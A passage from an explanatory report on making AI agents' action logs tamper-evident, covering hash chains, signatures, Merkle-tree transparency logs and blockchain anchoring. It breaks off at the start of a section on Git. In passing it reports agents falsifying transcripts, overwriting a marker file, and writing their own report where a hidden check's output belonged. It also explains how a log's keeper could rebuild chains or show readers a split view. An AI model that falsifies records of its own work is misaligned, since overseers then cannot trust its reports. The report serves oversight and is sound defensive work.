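The wiki's page history contains less information about the run than a harness's log does, but neither the volunteer nor the agent can ordinarily rewrite it. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes extending this advantage to every service that an agent calls. Figuera argues that when an agent's software is faulty or compromised, the code that misbehaves may also write the log, and that a company hosting the agent can change the log before its customer sees it. A notary's record is credible because the notary was present and is independent of the parties, and a site that receives a call is in a similar position.

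In Figuera's protocol, Sello, the agent presents a token that contains its owner's public encryption key. The site handles the request and writes a receipt with the type of action, the time, the result and hashes of the input and output. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it with its own key and sends it to a public log, where the owner can later collect it. In a test on a laptop with a simulated log, creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds.

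A receipt for the bridge edit would add little, because the wiki already shows the change to everyone. Receipts from the search service and the local-history site would be more useful, because their server logs are private. The volunteer could use those receipts to support the claim that the agent fetched the page before making the edit. The wiki's editors could not read the receipts unless the volunteer disclosed them.

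Sites have little reason to take on this work, and Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero. Figuera suggests that a legal duty, or payment systems that settle only when the site issues a receipt, might change this. Even with full adoption, a site could collude with the agent's host to issue false receipts. The keeper of the public log could also withhold receipts, returning ten when twenty exist, and each of the ten would pass every check. An agent that calls no participating site leaves no receipt.

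### Forty edits in one record, forty-three in the other

Signatures and hash chains protect the entries in a log, but they can't reveal an action that was never logged. A log with 40 entries passes the same checks whether the agent made 40 edits or 43. Signing the log after a complaint doesn't help either. Nian and colleagues note that a signature cannot certify what happened to a record before it was signed.

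It does help to compare the log with a record that another party made independently, much as an accountant compares a firm's books with its bank statement. Suppose the harness's log lists 40 successful edits, but the wiki's history lists 43 by the agent's account over the same period, so three entries appear to be missing from the log. To find out which, a reviewer pairs the edits by article and time, allowing for small differences between the clocks, and then compares the text. The result might look like this:

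| Comparison | Edits | What it shows | Explanations to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| In both, same text | 37 | The wiki saved what the log records | None needed |
| In both, different text | 1 | The text in the log is not the text that the wiki saved | The wiki's software reformatted the text, or someone altered the log |
| Only in the agent's log | 2 | The log claims a success that the history does not confirm | The edit changed nothing, so the wiki saved no new version; an administrator removed the page; the entry is false |
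| Only in the wiki's history | 5 | The account made edits that the log lacks | A script made them; someone deleted log entries; the volunteer edited by hand; a second agent used the account |

The totals add up (37 + 1 + 2 = 40 and 37 + 1 + 5 = 43), but they differ by only three, even though seven edits were unmatched and one text was altered. If five edits had been missing from each side, the totals would have been equal. A reviewer therefore has to compare the entries as well as the counts.

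The five edits that appear only in the history prove that the log is not a complete record of the account's activity, but not that the agent hid anything. If the edits follow one another within seconds, a script probably made them. If they fall in an evening when the agent was not running, the volunteer may have made them. An operator can prevent much of this doubt by giving each agent an account that nobody else uses.

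The likely explanation for the two edits that appear only in the log depends on who wrote the log. If the agent wrote it, the agent may have claimed work it never did, as with the missing push. If the harness wrote it, the reviewer should first check the wiki's reply to the call. Figuera discusses the equivalent case for receipts, in which an agent's log lists a call that no receipt confirms, and offers two explanations, that the agent is lying or that the site is colluding. Figuera's own account allows a third, that the receipt exists but the log's keeper failed to return it.

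A reviewer needs the history of the articles as well as their current text. In the module trials, agents sometimes deleted or overwrote the file that marked the hidden code as having run, and in one trial an agent wrote its own report to that location although the code had not run. The final files would have misled a reviewer in both situations, but the researchers could tell them apart by matching the agents' commands with the independent file history. Similarly, an agent that changes 1887 to 1889 and back again leaves the article's text unchanged but adds two entries to the page history.

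Reconciliation cannot detect an action that is missing from both records. The 43 edits all come from the one account that the reviewer knows about. If the agent also made edits from a second account, by a route that the harness did not log, the comparison would miss them. The second record must also actually be independent of the agent's log. On a company's internal wiki, the same administrator might control both the log and the page history, and could make them agree.

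## How do content hashes reveal a changed record?

The wiki's page history can confirm the text of the bridge edit, but no outside party holds a copy of the log entry stating whether the volunteer approved it, so there is no second record that could expose a false entry. A reviewer can still use a content hash to help check whether the entry has changed since the harness wrote it. A content hash is a short, fixed-length value computed from data, and it changes if the data changes.

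### What a hash function guarantees

A hash function is a procedure that anyone can run. SHA-256, the function in Sharif's log format, turns an input of any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. The same input always gives the same output, but changing one digit of a date gives an output that looks unrelated to the first. A reviewer who kept a record's hash can recompute it from the record a year later and compare the two hashes to learn whether the record has changed, though not what changed or who changed it.

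There are more possible inputs than outputs, so different inputs with the same hash must exist. The protection lies in the difficulty of finding them. NIST's *Hash Functions*, a reference page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists three properties that a sound function should have:

- **Collision resistance:** nobody can feasibly find any two different inputs with the same hash.
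- **Preimage resistance:** given a randomly chosen hash, nobody can feasibly find an input that produces it.
- **Second preimage resistance:** given one input, nobody can feasibly find a different input with the same hash.

A log's keeper who wants to replace an old entry without changing its hash needs a second preimage, a different text with the same hash. A keeper who plans ahead has an easier task. He could write two versions of an entry, "approver: none" and "approver: volunteer", and vary meaningless padding in each until the two hashes match. He could then log one version and later produce the other. Collision resistance prevents this. Preimage resistance matters when a log displays a hash in place of a text, because it stops readers from recovering the text from the hash.

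NIST rates SHA-256 at 128 bits of strength against collisions and 256 bits against preimages. Finding a collision should therefore take about 2^128 attempts, or some 10^16 years for a machine that makes a million billion attempts a second. Second preimages become slightly easier to find as the input gets longer. By NIST's formula, a 64-kilobyte record, the largest that Sharif recommends, loses 10 of the 256 bits. SHA-1, an older function long used by the version-control system Git, has less than 80 bits of strength against collisions, so it offers poor protection against a keeper who prepares two versions of a record in advance.

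### Why the record needs one fixed form

A hash function works on bytes, whereas software usually treats a record as a set of named fields. In JSON, a common text format for such records, the harness could write the bridge edit in either of these ways:

`{"old": "1887", "new": "1889"}`

`{"new":"1889","old":"1887"}`

A program that reads the fields would treat these as the same record, but their bytes differ, so their hashes differ too. The first might begin with 7c41 and the second with e09a. If a database stored the record and later returned its fields in another order, the hash would no longer match, and a reviewer would wrongly suspect tampering.

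The remedy is to convert every record to one canonical form before hashing it. *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)* (Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, RFC 8785) sets out the rules that Sharif's format uses. Software removes the spaces between elements, sorts the fields by name, including nested ones, and keeps list items in their original order. It writes each number in one fixed way, so 4.50 becomes 4.5 and 1E30 becomes 1e+30. Both versions of the bridge edit then become the second line above.

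Canonical form doesn't remove every ambiguity. The scheme leaves text unchanged, and Unicode allows "é" to be either one character or an "e" followed by a separate accent, so two bridge names that look identical on screen can have different hashes. Different numbers can also have the same hash. The scheme limits numbers to a precision at which 9007199254740993 rounds to 9007199254740992, so someone could change the last digit from 3 to 2 without changing the hash. Rundgren and colleagues recommend storing such long numbers as text.

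Their document is informational and not on the internet standards track. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) hash a binary format with fixed rules for ordering and numbers instead of JSON. Either approach works if the writer and the verifier use the same one.

### A chain of three records

If each record had only its own hash, someone could remove a record together with its hash and leave no trace. A hash chain prevents this by making each hash depend on the one before:

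h_i = H(h_(i−1) || r_i)

Here H is the hash function, r_i is the i-th record in canonical form, and || joins the two pieces end to end. The chain starts from a fixed value, h_0, which may be a row of zeros. Every hash therefore depends on all the records up to that point.

The log of the bridge edit might contain the following records. The hashes are invented and shortened to eight characters.

| i | Record r_i | Computation | h_i |
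|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fetch the local-history page | H(00000000 \|\| r_1) | 4be19c07 |
| 2 | Approval for the edit; approver: none | H(4be19c07 \|\| r_2) | 91b7e4d2 |
| 3 | Save the article; 1887 becomes 1889 | H(91b7e4d2 \|\| r_3) | d83f50a6 |

The wiki's editors complain that nobody approved the edit. The volunteer, who keeps the log, changes "approver: none" to "approver: volunteer" in record 2. For each record, a verifier recomputes the hash from the record and the stored hash before it, then compares the result with the record's own stored hash. Whether the verifier finds a mismatch depends on how much else the volunteer has changed.

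| What the volunteer changes | Check on record 1 | Check on record 2 | Check on record 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record 2 only | Passes | Fails: the result is 2a6d7713, but the log holds 91b7e4d2 | Passes |
| Record 2 and h_2 | Passes | Passes | Fails: the result is f5c8094e, but the log holds d83f50a6 |
| Record 2, h_2 and h_3 | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The chain in the last row is as valid as the original. Its final hash differs, but only someone who copied the original hash, d83f50a6, before the complaint can notice. Recomputing the chain is also quick. In tests on an ordinary computer, the hash-chained version of Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder took a median of 48 microseconds per event. At that speed, a keeper could rebuild a log of forty thousand edits in about two seconds.

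In the same tests, Bindschaedler and colleagues measured how well a bare chain detects interference by tampering with a log of 10,000 synthetic events at ten positions. The chain revealed every reordering and nine out of ten edits and deletions. It missed those that affected the last event, because this design stores each event's hash in the next event, and the last event has no successor. The 90 per cent rate mostly reflects the choice of positions, since only one of the 10,000 events was exposed. The chain detected none of the forks, in which a second, internally valid history branches off from the first. The volunteer's rewritten log is such a fork. Detection rose to 100 per cent only when the test compared the forked history with hashes already published elsewhere.

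### What signatures and changing keys add

A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a private key can produce for a record, and that anyone with the matching public key can check. Sharif's format has an optional field for a signature, computed over the canonical record without the signature itself. If entries are signed, an intruder or a colleague without the key can still alter a record and recompute the hashes, but can't produce a valid signature for the altered version. The volunteer can, because they have the key.

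A signature can still be evidence against its own key holder, but only if the editors received the first version of the log. If they received one signed log in October and a different one in November, they would have two conflicting statements that only the key holder, or someone who stole the key, could have signed. The signature does not establish when the volunteer made it, because he filled in the record's time field himself. Sharif allows an entry to carry a token from an independent timestamping authority, which would show that the record existed by a certain time.

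An honest keeper can also lose control of the machine to an intruder. *Forward Integrity for Secure Audit Logs*, a 1997 technical report by Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee, is about protecting entries written before such a break-in. The intruder will find any key on the machine, so that key must not make it possible to forge earlier entries. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a method of this kind that requires little computation. It prevents the intruder from reading earlier entries or changing them without detection.

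The usual construction works as follows.

1. The logging machine and a trusted party start with the same secret key, K_1.
2. The machine attaches to each record a message authentication code, a tag computed from the record and the current key.
3. At the end of each period it computes the next key, K_(t+1) = H(K_t), and erases the old one.
4. The trusted party, which still has K_1, can later recompute every key and check every tag.

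An intruder who arrives in the third period finds K_3 on the machine and can compute K_4 and all later keys, so he can forge entries from then on. To alter an entry from the second period, he would need K_2, and recovering it from K_3 means finding a preimage. An auditor must start from the first key to reach a later one. When keys change often, this can take millions of hash computations for a single record, according to *Even More Practical Secure Logging*, which proposes a faster way to reach a given key.

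Forward integrity would help against an agent that gained access to its own log halfway through a run, as long as the agent couldn't reach the keys before then. METR's finding that agents had falsified parts of some transcripts suggests that this scenario is realistic. Forward integrity would not help the wiki's editors against the volunteer, who chose the first key and could have kept a copy. Asking for the key would not let the editors establish whether the log had been changed either, because anyone who can check these tags can also forge them.

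Nian and colleagues define four levels of protection without considering who the attacker is. The last column of the table below adds what a dishonest keeper could still do.

| Level | Definition | What the keeper could still do |
|---|---|---|
| 0: none | Anyone with access can change entries undetected | Change anything |
| 1: append-only | Nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no hashes bind them | Lift the restriction, if he administers the storage |
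| 2: hash-chained | Changing one entry invalidates the links after it | Recompute the links |
| 3: signed | A third party can verify entries without relying on the original system | Recompute the links and sign again |

The scale seems to rank logs correctly when the threat is an outside intruder, but not when it is the log's keeper. A signed log that never left the keeper's machine is at level 3, yet it is weaker against tampering by the keeper than a level 2 unsigned chain whose latest hash the wiki's editors already hold. Nian and colleagues place Aegis at the top level, but the rating does not depend on who has the signing key.

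According to the survey, only two of the approaches it covers offer any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection. Several of the others are safety benchmarks and audit frameworks that were never meant to be logging systems, so the count is weak evidence of how rare protected logs are in deployed products.

### Proving a text without displaying it

A log can include the hash of a text without showing the text itself, as Sharif's format does with inputs. The hash still commits the log's keeper to that text. For example, the log can include a hash of the instruction that the volunteer gave the agent. In a dispute, he can produce the instruction, and the editors can check it against the hash.

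An auditor can therefore check a log's integrity without reading its contents. *PALA-1 Audit Records* (2026), a draft format for devices with little computing power and no contact with an outside witness, makes this a design requirement. Its integrity check needs no key and computes one hash per record without processing the records' contents. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the full content of each event and store it outside the chain. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can then receive the keys to only those three.

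A bare hash hides text poorly when the text is short or easy to guess. If the log contains only the hash of the new opening date, a reader can hash every year from 1800 to 1999 and find the match within 200 attempts. A ten-digit telephone number has 10 billion possible values, but a program testing a million a second would try them all in under three hours. This is consistent with preimage resistance, because NIST's definition concerns a randomly chosen hash, whereas here the reader knows roughly what the text looks like. Sharif is right that hashing inputs and outputs keeps raw personal data out of the log, but hashing offers less privacy than it may appear to.

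Storing the original encrypted elsewhere does not prevent someone from confirming a guess at its content if the log still holds a hash of the unencrypted text. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, the auditor decrypts an event and checks that its hash matches the value in the chain. Someone without the key who guessed the entire content could hash the guess and make the same comparison.

The remedy is a salt, a long random value joined to the text before hashing, so that the log contains H(salt || text). With a salt of 128 random bits, a reader who guesses "1889" would still have to try up to 2^128 salts to confirm it. The keeper stores the salt with the text, outside the log, and must keep it secret until a reviewer needs to check the entry, when the keeper discloses both. Collision resistance prevents the keeper from later finding a different salt and text that produce the same hash.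 Each value needs its own salt, because disclosing a shared one would expose the other values to guessing. If the keeper loses the salt, reviewers can no longer verify the text.

### When someone asks for erasure

Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people a right, with exceptions, to have an organisation erase their personal data. Suppose a company hosts the agent and keeps its log, and the volunteer named as approver in record 2 demands erasure. If the company deletes the record, the check on record 3 fails, just as it would if the company had deleted record 2 to cover something up. The company could recompute the chain to hide the gap, but the chain is meant to expose that kind of change.

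The simplest solution is to store the name outside the chain from the start and put only a salted hash of it inside. The company can then delete the name and every copy of the salt, and the chain will still pass verification. After that, nobody can test a guessed name against the hash or use the hash to prove who approved the edit.

Sharif provides for "tombstone" records, which replace the content of a deleted record while preserving the chain. The original hash must be kept somewhere for the next link to hold, so a reviewer can still check the neighbouring records but not the erased one. An optional content fingerprint, a hash of the full content and any reasoning computed before redaction, lets someone verify after an erasure that the content once existed. But a person with a copy of the erased text, or a good guess at it, could use the fingerprint to confirm that text. Adding a salt and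 then destroying it would prevent this, but would also make the fingerprint useless as evidence. Sharif describes the format as compatible with Article 17, though that seems to depend on whether a testable hash of erased data still counts as personal data.

Bindschaedler and colleagues propose erasing content by destroying the keys that decrypt it. Their system derives each event's key from a batch key, and the batch key from a master secret. Deleting an event's key is therefore useless on its own, because the operator can derive it again. They say the operator must destroy or re-encrypt the batch key. By the same reasoning, the operator must also destroy the master secret if the batch key can be derived from it. With batches of 100 events, as in most of their tests, destroying one batch key would also make the other 99 events unreadable unless the operator had saved them under new keys.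 They do not claim that this satisfies the GDPR. They say compliance depends on the jurisdiction, what the remaining metadata reveals and the retention rules.

### Halo-record and the limits of a self-held chain

Halo-record, an open-source Python package by Brian Kuan, implements several of these mechanisms. It records each of an agent's tool calls, model calls, data accesses and approvals on its own line. Help Net Security's August 2026 article *Halo-record* describes how the package replaces raw inputs with hashes and short summaries, and removes secrets and personal data from the summaries by matching common patterns. This matching could presumably miss personal information in an unusual format.

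According to the project's page, *halo-record*, the software hashes each record by leaving out the field for the record's own hash, including the previous record's hash, converting the result to the RFC 8785 form and applying SHA-256. The first record uses 64 zeros as the previous hash. Because no step requires a secret, the chain can be verified by any customer and also rebuilt by any operator.

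The page advertises an audit trail that "the vendor runs but cannot edit". Further down, it acknowledges that an operator could remove the records of a bad day and rebuild the chain, or leave some actions unrecorded, without creating any inconsistency. Kuan, posting as brian_kuan in *Show HN*, a July 2026 discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News, also wrote that a self-held chain proves that nobody edited the log, but not that nothing is missing.

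An operator who can delete a record and rebuild the chain can also edit one. In the bridge example, deleting record 2 requires one new hash, for record 3, and altering it requires two. A self-held chain therefore can't prove that nobody edited the log or that the log is complete. *PALA-1 Audit Records* uses the more accurate term "internal consistency" for what such a check establishes, and treats completeness as a separate question that requires something external.

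In the same discussion, Kuan agreed that the protection depends on publishing checkpoints. His software can periodically send an outside witness the number of records and the latest hash, but not the records' contents. He has a commercial reason to point out the gap, because he hopes to fund the project by running such a witness as a paid service. The worked example shows the same gap without relying on his word. A witness run by the vendor would not close that gap for the vendor's customers.

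## What does a public transparency log add?

The volunteer can rebuild a self-held hash chain because nobody else has a copy of its latest hash. A transparency log is a public, append-only log whose keeper regularly publishes a hash of the entire contents, so outsiders can catch the keeper removing or changing entries. Browsers rely on such logs to check website certificates, and two proposals from 2026 apply the same technique to AI agents.

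### DigiNotar and the public log of certificates

A certificate is a signed file that tells a browser which encryption key belongs to a website. Companies called certificate authorities issue certificates, and a browser accepts one for any site from any authority on its trusted list. In the summer of 2011, an intruder used the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, to issue 531 fraudulent certificates, according to iTnews' *DigiNotar investigators uncover woeful security*. One covered Google's sites. Requests that relied on it came from about 300,000 internet addresses, almost all in Iran, where someone was probably intercepting the traffic.

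The intrusion began nearly three months before DigiNotar revoked the false Google certificate. *Operation Black Tulip*, by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, notes that an independent auditor had examined the company every year. Google could have recognised the certificate as false at once, because it had never ordered it, but it had no public list to check. The certificate came to light only when someone posted it online in late August.

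Google engineers responded with Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that now works roughly as follows.

1. The authority sends each new certificate, or an advance version of it, to one or more public logs.
2. The log's keeper returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate within a fixed period, currently 24 hours.
3. The website presents the timestamps with its certificate. Chrome, Safari and Firefox reject certificates that lack them.
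4. A monitor, which is a program that reads every new entry, looks for the site's name and alerts its owner.
5. An owner who did not order the certificate asks the authority to revoke it.

An intruder at an authority therefore has to log a false certificate for browsers to accept it, and the site's owner can then see it. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, calculate that a wrongly issued certificate can be in use for at most twice the permitted delay before monitors can see it, or two days if the delay is 24 hours. This assumes that the log works correctly, and the owner still has to be watching. Their 2021 specification is experimental, and working logs still follow the first version, from 2013, which builds its tree of hashes in the same way.

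### How a Merkle tree commits to every entry

The published hash has to depend on every entry, and outsiders need a cheap way to check one entry against it. A Merkle tree, which Ralph Merkle introduced in 1979, meets both needs by hashing entries in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one hash remains. Certificate Transparency uses two formulas:

Leaf hash = H(0x00 || entry)

Node hash = H(0x01 || left || right)

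The single bytes 0x00 and 0x01 mark the two kinds of input. Without them, a keeper could join the two hashes below a node and present the result as a log entry, because it would have the same hash as the node.

Suppose the volunteer's agent has a log with eight entries, e1 to e8, and e3 reads "approval for the edit; approver: none". In the diagram, L3 is the leaf hash of e3, N34 is the node above L3 and L4, and R8 is the root, the single hash at the top.

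```
                     R8
               /             \
        N1234                   N5678
       /     \                 /     \
   N12         N34         N56         N78
  /   \       /   \       /   \       /   \
 L1   L2     L3   L4     L5   L6     L7   L8
```

The wiki's editors have R8, which the keeper has published, and a copy of e3. They want to know whether e3 is really in the log. The keeper sends them an inclusion proof consisting of three hashes, L4, N12 and N5678, and they compute:

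1. L3 = H(0x00 || e3)
2. N34 = H(0x01 || L3 || L4)
3. N1234 = H(0x01 || N12 || N34)
4. Root = H(0x01 || N1234 || N5678)

If the result equals R8, then e3 is the third entry in the log. If the volunteer had given them a version of e3 that named an approver, L3 and every hash above it would be different.

The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, and doubling the number of entries adds only one level. Twenty levels are enough for 2^20 entries (about a million), so about twenty hashes (640 bytes with SHA-256) can prove that an entry is in a log of that size. The editors do not need to see any other entries.

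### Checking that the log has only grown

An inclusion proof applies to one version of the log. The keeper provides a consistency proof to show that a later version preserves everything in an earlier one.

Suppose the editors saved the root when the log had four entries. That root, R4, is the hash labelled N1234 in the diagram. The keeper has since added four entries and published R8. The consistency proof is a single hash, N5678, and the editors check whether

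H(0x01 || R4 || N5678) = R8

If the volunteer had meanwhile changed e3 to "approver: volunteer", N1234 would no longer equal the saved R4, and he would need to find a collision to pass the check. He could instead publish a root that builds on R4, but then he could not produce an inclusion proof for the altered e3.

This proof is short because four is a power of two, which makes the old root a node in the new tree. A proof from three entries to eight takes four hashes: L3, L4, N12 and N5678. The editors combine N12 with L3 to reproduce the old root, then use all four to reproduce the new one. By Laurie and colleagues' formula, a consistency proof for a log of a million entries has at most 21 hashes.

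Editors who had saved an old hash from a simple hash chain could detect the same change, but they would have to process every later record. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) showed how a tree could avoid this for a growing log. A hash chain might need 800 megabytes of data to prove that a randomly chosen event was in a log of 80 million, while Crosby and Wallach's prototype needed about 3 kilobytes. Laurie and colleagues describe their own tree as essentially the same, apart from how it handles incomplete levels. The tree makes checking practical for people who care about only a few entries.

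### The split view, and what a witness does about it

Both proofs start from a root the reader already has, but neither can show whether other readers received the same one. The volunteer could keep two logs, one with "approver: none" for the editors and one with "approver: volunteer" for an outside auditor. Each log would grow consistently and pass every check. Because of this problem, called a split view, Laurie and colleagues say users must treat each log as a trusted third party. They leave the remedy outside their specification.

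A split view is difficult to maintain. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) explains that a reader who has accepted one false root will require every later root to be consistent with it. The keeper must therefore serve that reader a separate version of the log forever, and a single comparison with another reader's root can expose the deception. The keeper also signs each root together with the log's size and the time to make a "signed tree head". Two signed heads with the same size but different roots prove misconduct, unless someone stole the signing key.

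Readers still have to compare signed roots. Crosby and Wallach suggested that readers pass them to one another and to auditors, which is known as gossip, or that the keeper publish each root where everyone sees the same copy. Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues found in *Think Global, Act Local* (2020) that most proposed systems relied on gossip, but the few existing gossip protocols were not suited to near-term deployment.

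A witness can make the comparison for readers. It stores the last tree head it signed and requests a consistency proof from the keeper between that head and each new one. If the proof is valid, the witness signs the new head. Readers accept only heads that enough witnesses have signed.

Requiring more signatures makes it harder for the keeper to get two conflicting heads accepted. If there are n witnesses and readers require t signatures, at least 2t − n witnesses must break the rules by signing both heads. With five witnesses and a threshold of three, one dishonest witness could be enough. A threshold of four would require three dishonest witnesses. If readers accepted only two signatures, the keeper could show each version to a different pair of honest witnesses and get both signed.

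A witness never has to read the log's entries, so witnessing takes little work and the contents stay confidential. But for the same reason, a witness will sign the head of a log full of false entries as long as the log only grows.

### AGTP-LOG: a public register of agents

*AGTP Transparency Log Protocol* (Hood, 2026) adapts Certificate Transparency to AI agents. AGTP, the Agent Transfer Protocol, is Hood's proposed protocol for agents' communications, and AGTP-LOG is its log. A "governance platform" creates a signed founding document for each agent and uses its hash as the agent's permanent identifier. The platform then records the agent's creation in a log built on Laurie and colleagues' tree and issues a signed receipt. The receipt contains the entry's hash and position, a signed tree head and an inclusion proof, so someone with the entry and the platform's public key can check for themselves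 that the entry is in the log.

The log must accept five kinds of event: an agent's creation, suspension, reinstatement, deprecation and revocation. If the volunteer's agent were registered, the wiki's editors could confirm that it existed and check for any recorded suspension on the day of the bridge edit. Because none of the five events is an action, the editors would not find the search, the local-history page, the approval or the edit. Platforms may log other kinds of event if they register those kinds first.

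Hood's main security claim is that an agent cannot forge its own trail, because the platform signs the entries. Signing does not protect against a dishonest platform, which issues the statements and runs the log. Outsiders are not allowed to submit entries. Hood acknowledges that a compromised platform could backdate statements, refuse valid ones or show different readers different versions of the log. The draft recommends witnesses for anyone worried about this, but leaves the rules for witnesses and monitors to a later version. Readers can already request consistency proofs, but they have to arrange among themselves to compare what they see.

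One step also appears circular as written. The platform must log the founding document under the agent's identifier, obtain a receipt, and put the receipt in the document. But the identifier is the hash of the finished document, so the platform cannot compute it until it has the receipt. Leaving the receipt out of the hashed part of the document would solve the problem.

Version 02, dated 26 May 2026, is an individual's internet draft with no IETF stream, and it expires on 27 November unless Hood renews it. It mentions an implementation of a separate log that each server keeps for its agents, but it names no public log in operation and reports no measurements. Hood also presents such logs as a way to meet Article 12 of the EU AI Act, which he says requires "cryptographically verifiable provenance" for high-risk systems. Bindschaedler and colleagues are closer to the article's wording when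 they say that it requires automatic recording of events but does not prescribe cryptographic protection.

### Agent Flight Recorder: a blockchain as the outside party

Bindschaedler and colleagues' Agent Flight Recorder (September 2026) does log actions. To protect the log against its keeper, it uses a blockchain, a ledger that many computers hold in common so that no single party can easily rewrite it. The recorder divides the log into batches called epochs, for example of 100 events, and builds a Merkle tree for each. If M_t is the root of the tree for epoch t, the recorder computes

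R_t = H(M_t || R_(t−1))

It then sends R_t to a small program on the blockchain, which stores it with the time, the sender's address and a link to the previous value. This is called anchoring. The values form a hash chain, so removing a whole epoch breaks the chain. The events themselves stay with the operator.

The blockchain shows everyone the same root, which is the witness function that matters most against a split view. If the volunteer had anchored the log with "approver: none", he could not later claim to have anchored the other version. If he anchored a second root for the same epoch from the same address, the first would count and the second would be evidence against him.

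Anchoring more often costs more but shortens the time in which someone can rewrite recent events undetected. The table gives the estimated cost of anchoring 100,000 events, at one event per second, on the main Ethereum blockchain and on a cheaper network built on top of it.

| Events per epoch | Time per epoch | Main Ethereum network | Cheaper network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
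| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

Bindschaedler and colleagues measured how much computation each transaction used, but the dollar amounts depend on the fees and currency price they assumed. The volunteer's agent would also produce events far less steadily. A short run on one bridge might log six events, so an epoch of 100 events could stay open for days, and the volunteer could rewrite the entries before it closed. Closing the epoch after every run would prevent this and would cost about a fifth of a cent per run on the cheaper network.

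With anchoring, the recorder's median time stays at about 48 microseconds per event, and each event takes up 512 bytes. A plain log in the same test took 20 microseconds and 272 bytes, so the increase over ordinary logging was about 28 microseconds and 240 bytes, although the paper describes the full amounts as what the system "adds". Roughly one event in a hundred took much longer, about 30 milliseconds, because the recorder had to close an epoch and sign a transaction. That figure excludes the time to send the transaction over the network, which the recorder could do in the background.

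The evidence comes from a prototype of about 1,500 lines. Its developers sent 100 transactions to a test network. The events they used were mostly synthetic, but 38 came from five real runs of a coding agent. They report no use outside these tests and did not compare the system experimentally with a conventional transparency log.

They argue that a blockchain is worthwhile when the parties to a dispute have not agreed in advance on a neutral third party. If they have, an ordinary transparency log may be cheaper and simpler. But anchoring still requires some prior arrangements. The editors must know which blockchain address belongs to the volunteer's agent, which the operator announces separately. A volunteer with two addresses could anchor two histories and wait for a complaint before deciding which address to announce. To prevent this, the editors would need the address before the dispute.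 They could instead ask for the log's latest root with every edit and store it themselves, so that the wiki wouldn't need an outside witness. In either case, the volunteer would also have to preserve and disclose the records, because a root alone doesn't show what happened.

### Who would watch an agent's entries?

All these designs depend on auditing. Crosby and Wallach write that "Tamper-evidence requires auditing." A keeper who knows that nobody will ever check a particular root can safely tamper with the entries beneath it. Someone also has to read the entries, because consistency proofs can't reveal that an entry is wrong.

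Certificate Transparency has people with good reasons to do this.

| | Website certificates | Edits by an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who has a reason to look? | The owner of the domain named in the entry | Often nobody in particular |
| Can that person recognise a bad entry? | Yes, the owner knows which certificates it ordered | Usually only by checking the source |
| What forces entries into the log? | Browsers reject unlogged certificates | Nothing at present |
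| What can the person do? | Ask the authority to revoke the certificate | Revert the edit or report the account |

Nobody owns the opening date of a bridge in the way that someone owns a domain. Editors who follow the article would see the new date in its page history anyway, so a public log would help them mainly by showing the instruction, the approval and the sources. The volunteer is better placed to recognise a wrong entry. If someone else's agent acted under his agent's identity, he would know that the entry wasn't his and would have every reason to object. This is the closest parallel to a domain owner finding a false certificate, and a register of agents such as AGTP-LOG might help him find such entries.

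The parallel fails when the volunteer's own agent makes the mistake, because the volunteer would be checking himself and may prefer that nobody notice. A domain owner, by contrast, checks the conduct of the certificate authority.

Other people affected by an agent's actions, such as someone whose biography it has edited, could watch for relevant entries if they didn't have to read the entire log. Crosby and Wallach designed a method for this. Each entry has labels, such as the name of the article, and each node of the tree combines the labels of everything below it. The hashes also cover the labels. A reader who asks for all entries about one article receives them with a proof that the skipped parts of the tree contain no others with that label. The proof protects against a keeper who hides results, but not against a client who mislabels an entry.

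Privacy makes public monitoring of agents harder. Monitors can recognise a bad certificate because the logs publish certificates in full, and Laurie and colleagues note that even this can reveal domain names that would otherwise be hard to discover. A public log of the volunteer's instructions and reading would expose much more. Agent Flight Recorder avoids that exposure by publishing only roots, but the public can then check only that the operator anchors regularly, and can't monitor what the agent did.

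Payment could give people some of the missing motive to check logs. Crosby and Wallach imagine accounting firms auditing their corporate customers' logs. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest that operators put down a deposit that anyone who proves fraud could claim, so that "someone does verify what anyone can". The deposit seems workable for conflicting roots, which a program can check. It would be much harder to use for a wrong date, because someone would have to judge whether the source supported the date.

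Domain owners' monitoring is also more effective because browsers require certificates to be logged. A wiki could similarly refuse edits from declared agents unless they came with a receipt from an approved log. Every edit it accepted from a declared agent would then be logged, provided the log's operator added the entries its receipts promised. An agent that posed as a human editor would escape the rule, and the wiki could not require agents to log what they did on other sites.

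### A valid proof of a false entry

If Certificate Transparency had existed in 2011 and the intruder had logged the false Google certificate, its inclusion proof would have been valid. The log would have correctly recorded that DigiNotar's systems issued the certificate, even though it was fraudulent. Google could have exposed the fraud only by comparing the entry with what it knew about its own certificates.

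The same applies to the approval record. If the volunteer writes "approver: volunteer" without having approved anything, the tree commits to the false statement just as it would to a true one. Crosby and Wallach accept this limit, noting that a malicious client "could insert garbage".

A public log restricts when the volunteer can lie. With a self-held chain, he can wait for a complaint and then invent an approval for the disputed edit. If he must publish a root soon after each edit, he has to invent an approval for every edit that might be challenged before publishing the root, without knowing what other evidence the editors will find, such as a message showing that he was unaware of the edit.

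## What does committing the log to a public repository achieve?

A volunteer who wants to publish his agent's log can already keep it in a public Git repository, without a transparency log or a blockchain. Git, the version-control system that most software projects use, stores successive versions of a set of files and links them by hash. Hosts such as GitHub and GitLab publish repositories free of charge, and anyone can download a full copy, including the hash chain. However, Git also includes commands that the volunteer could use to rewrite the chain.

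### How Git links its versions

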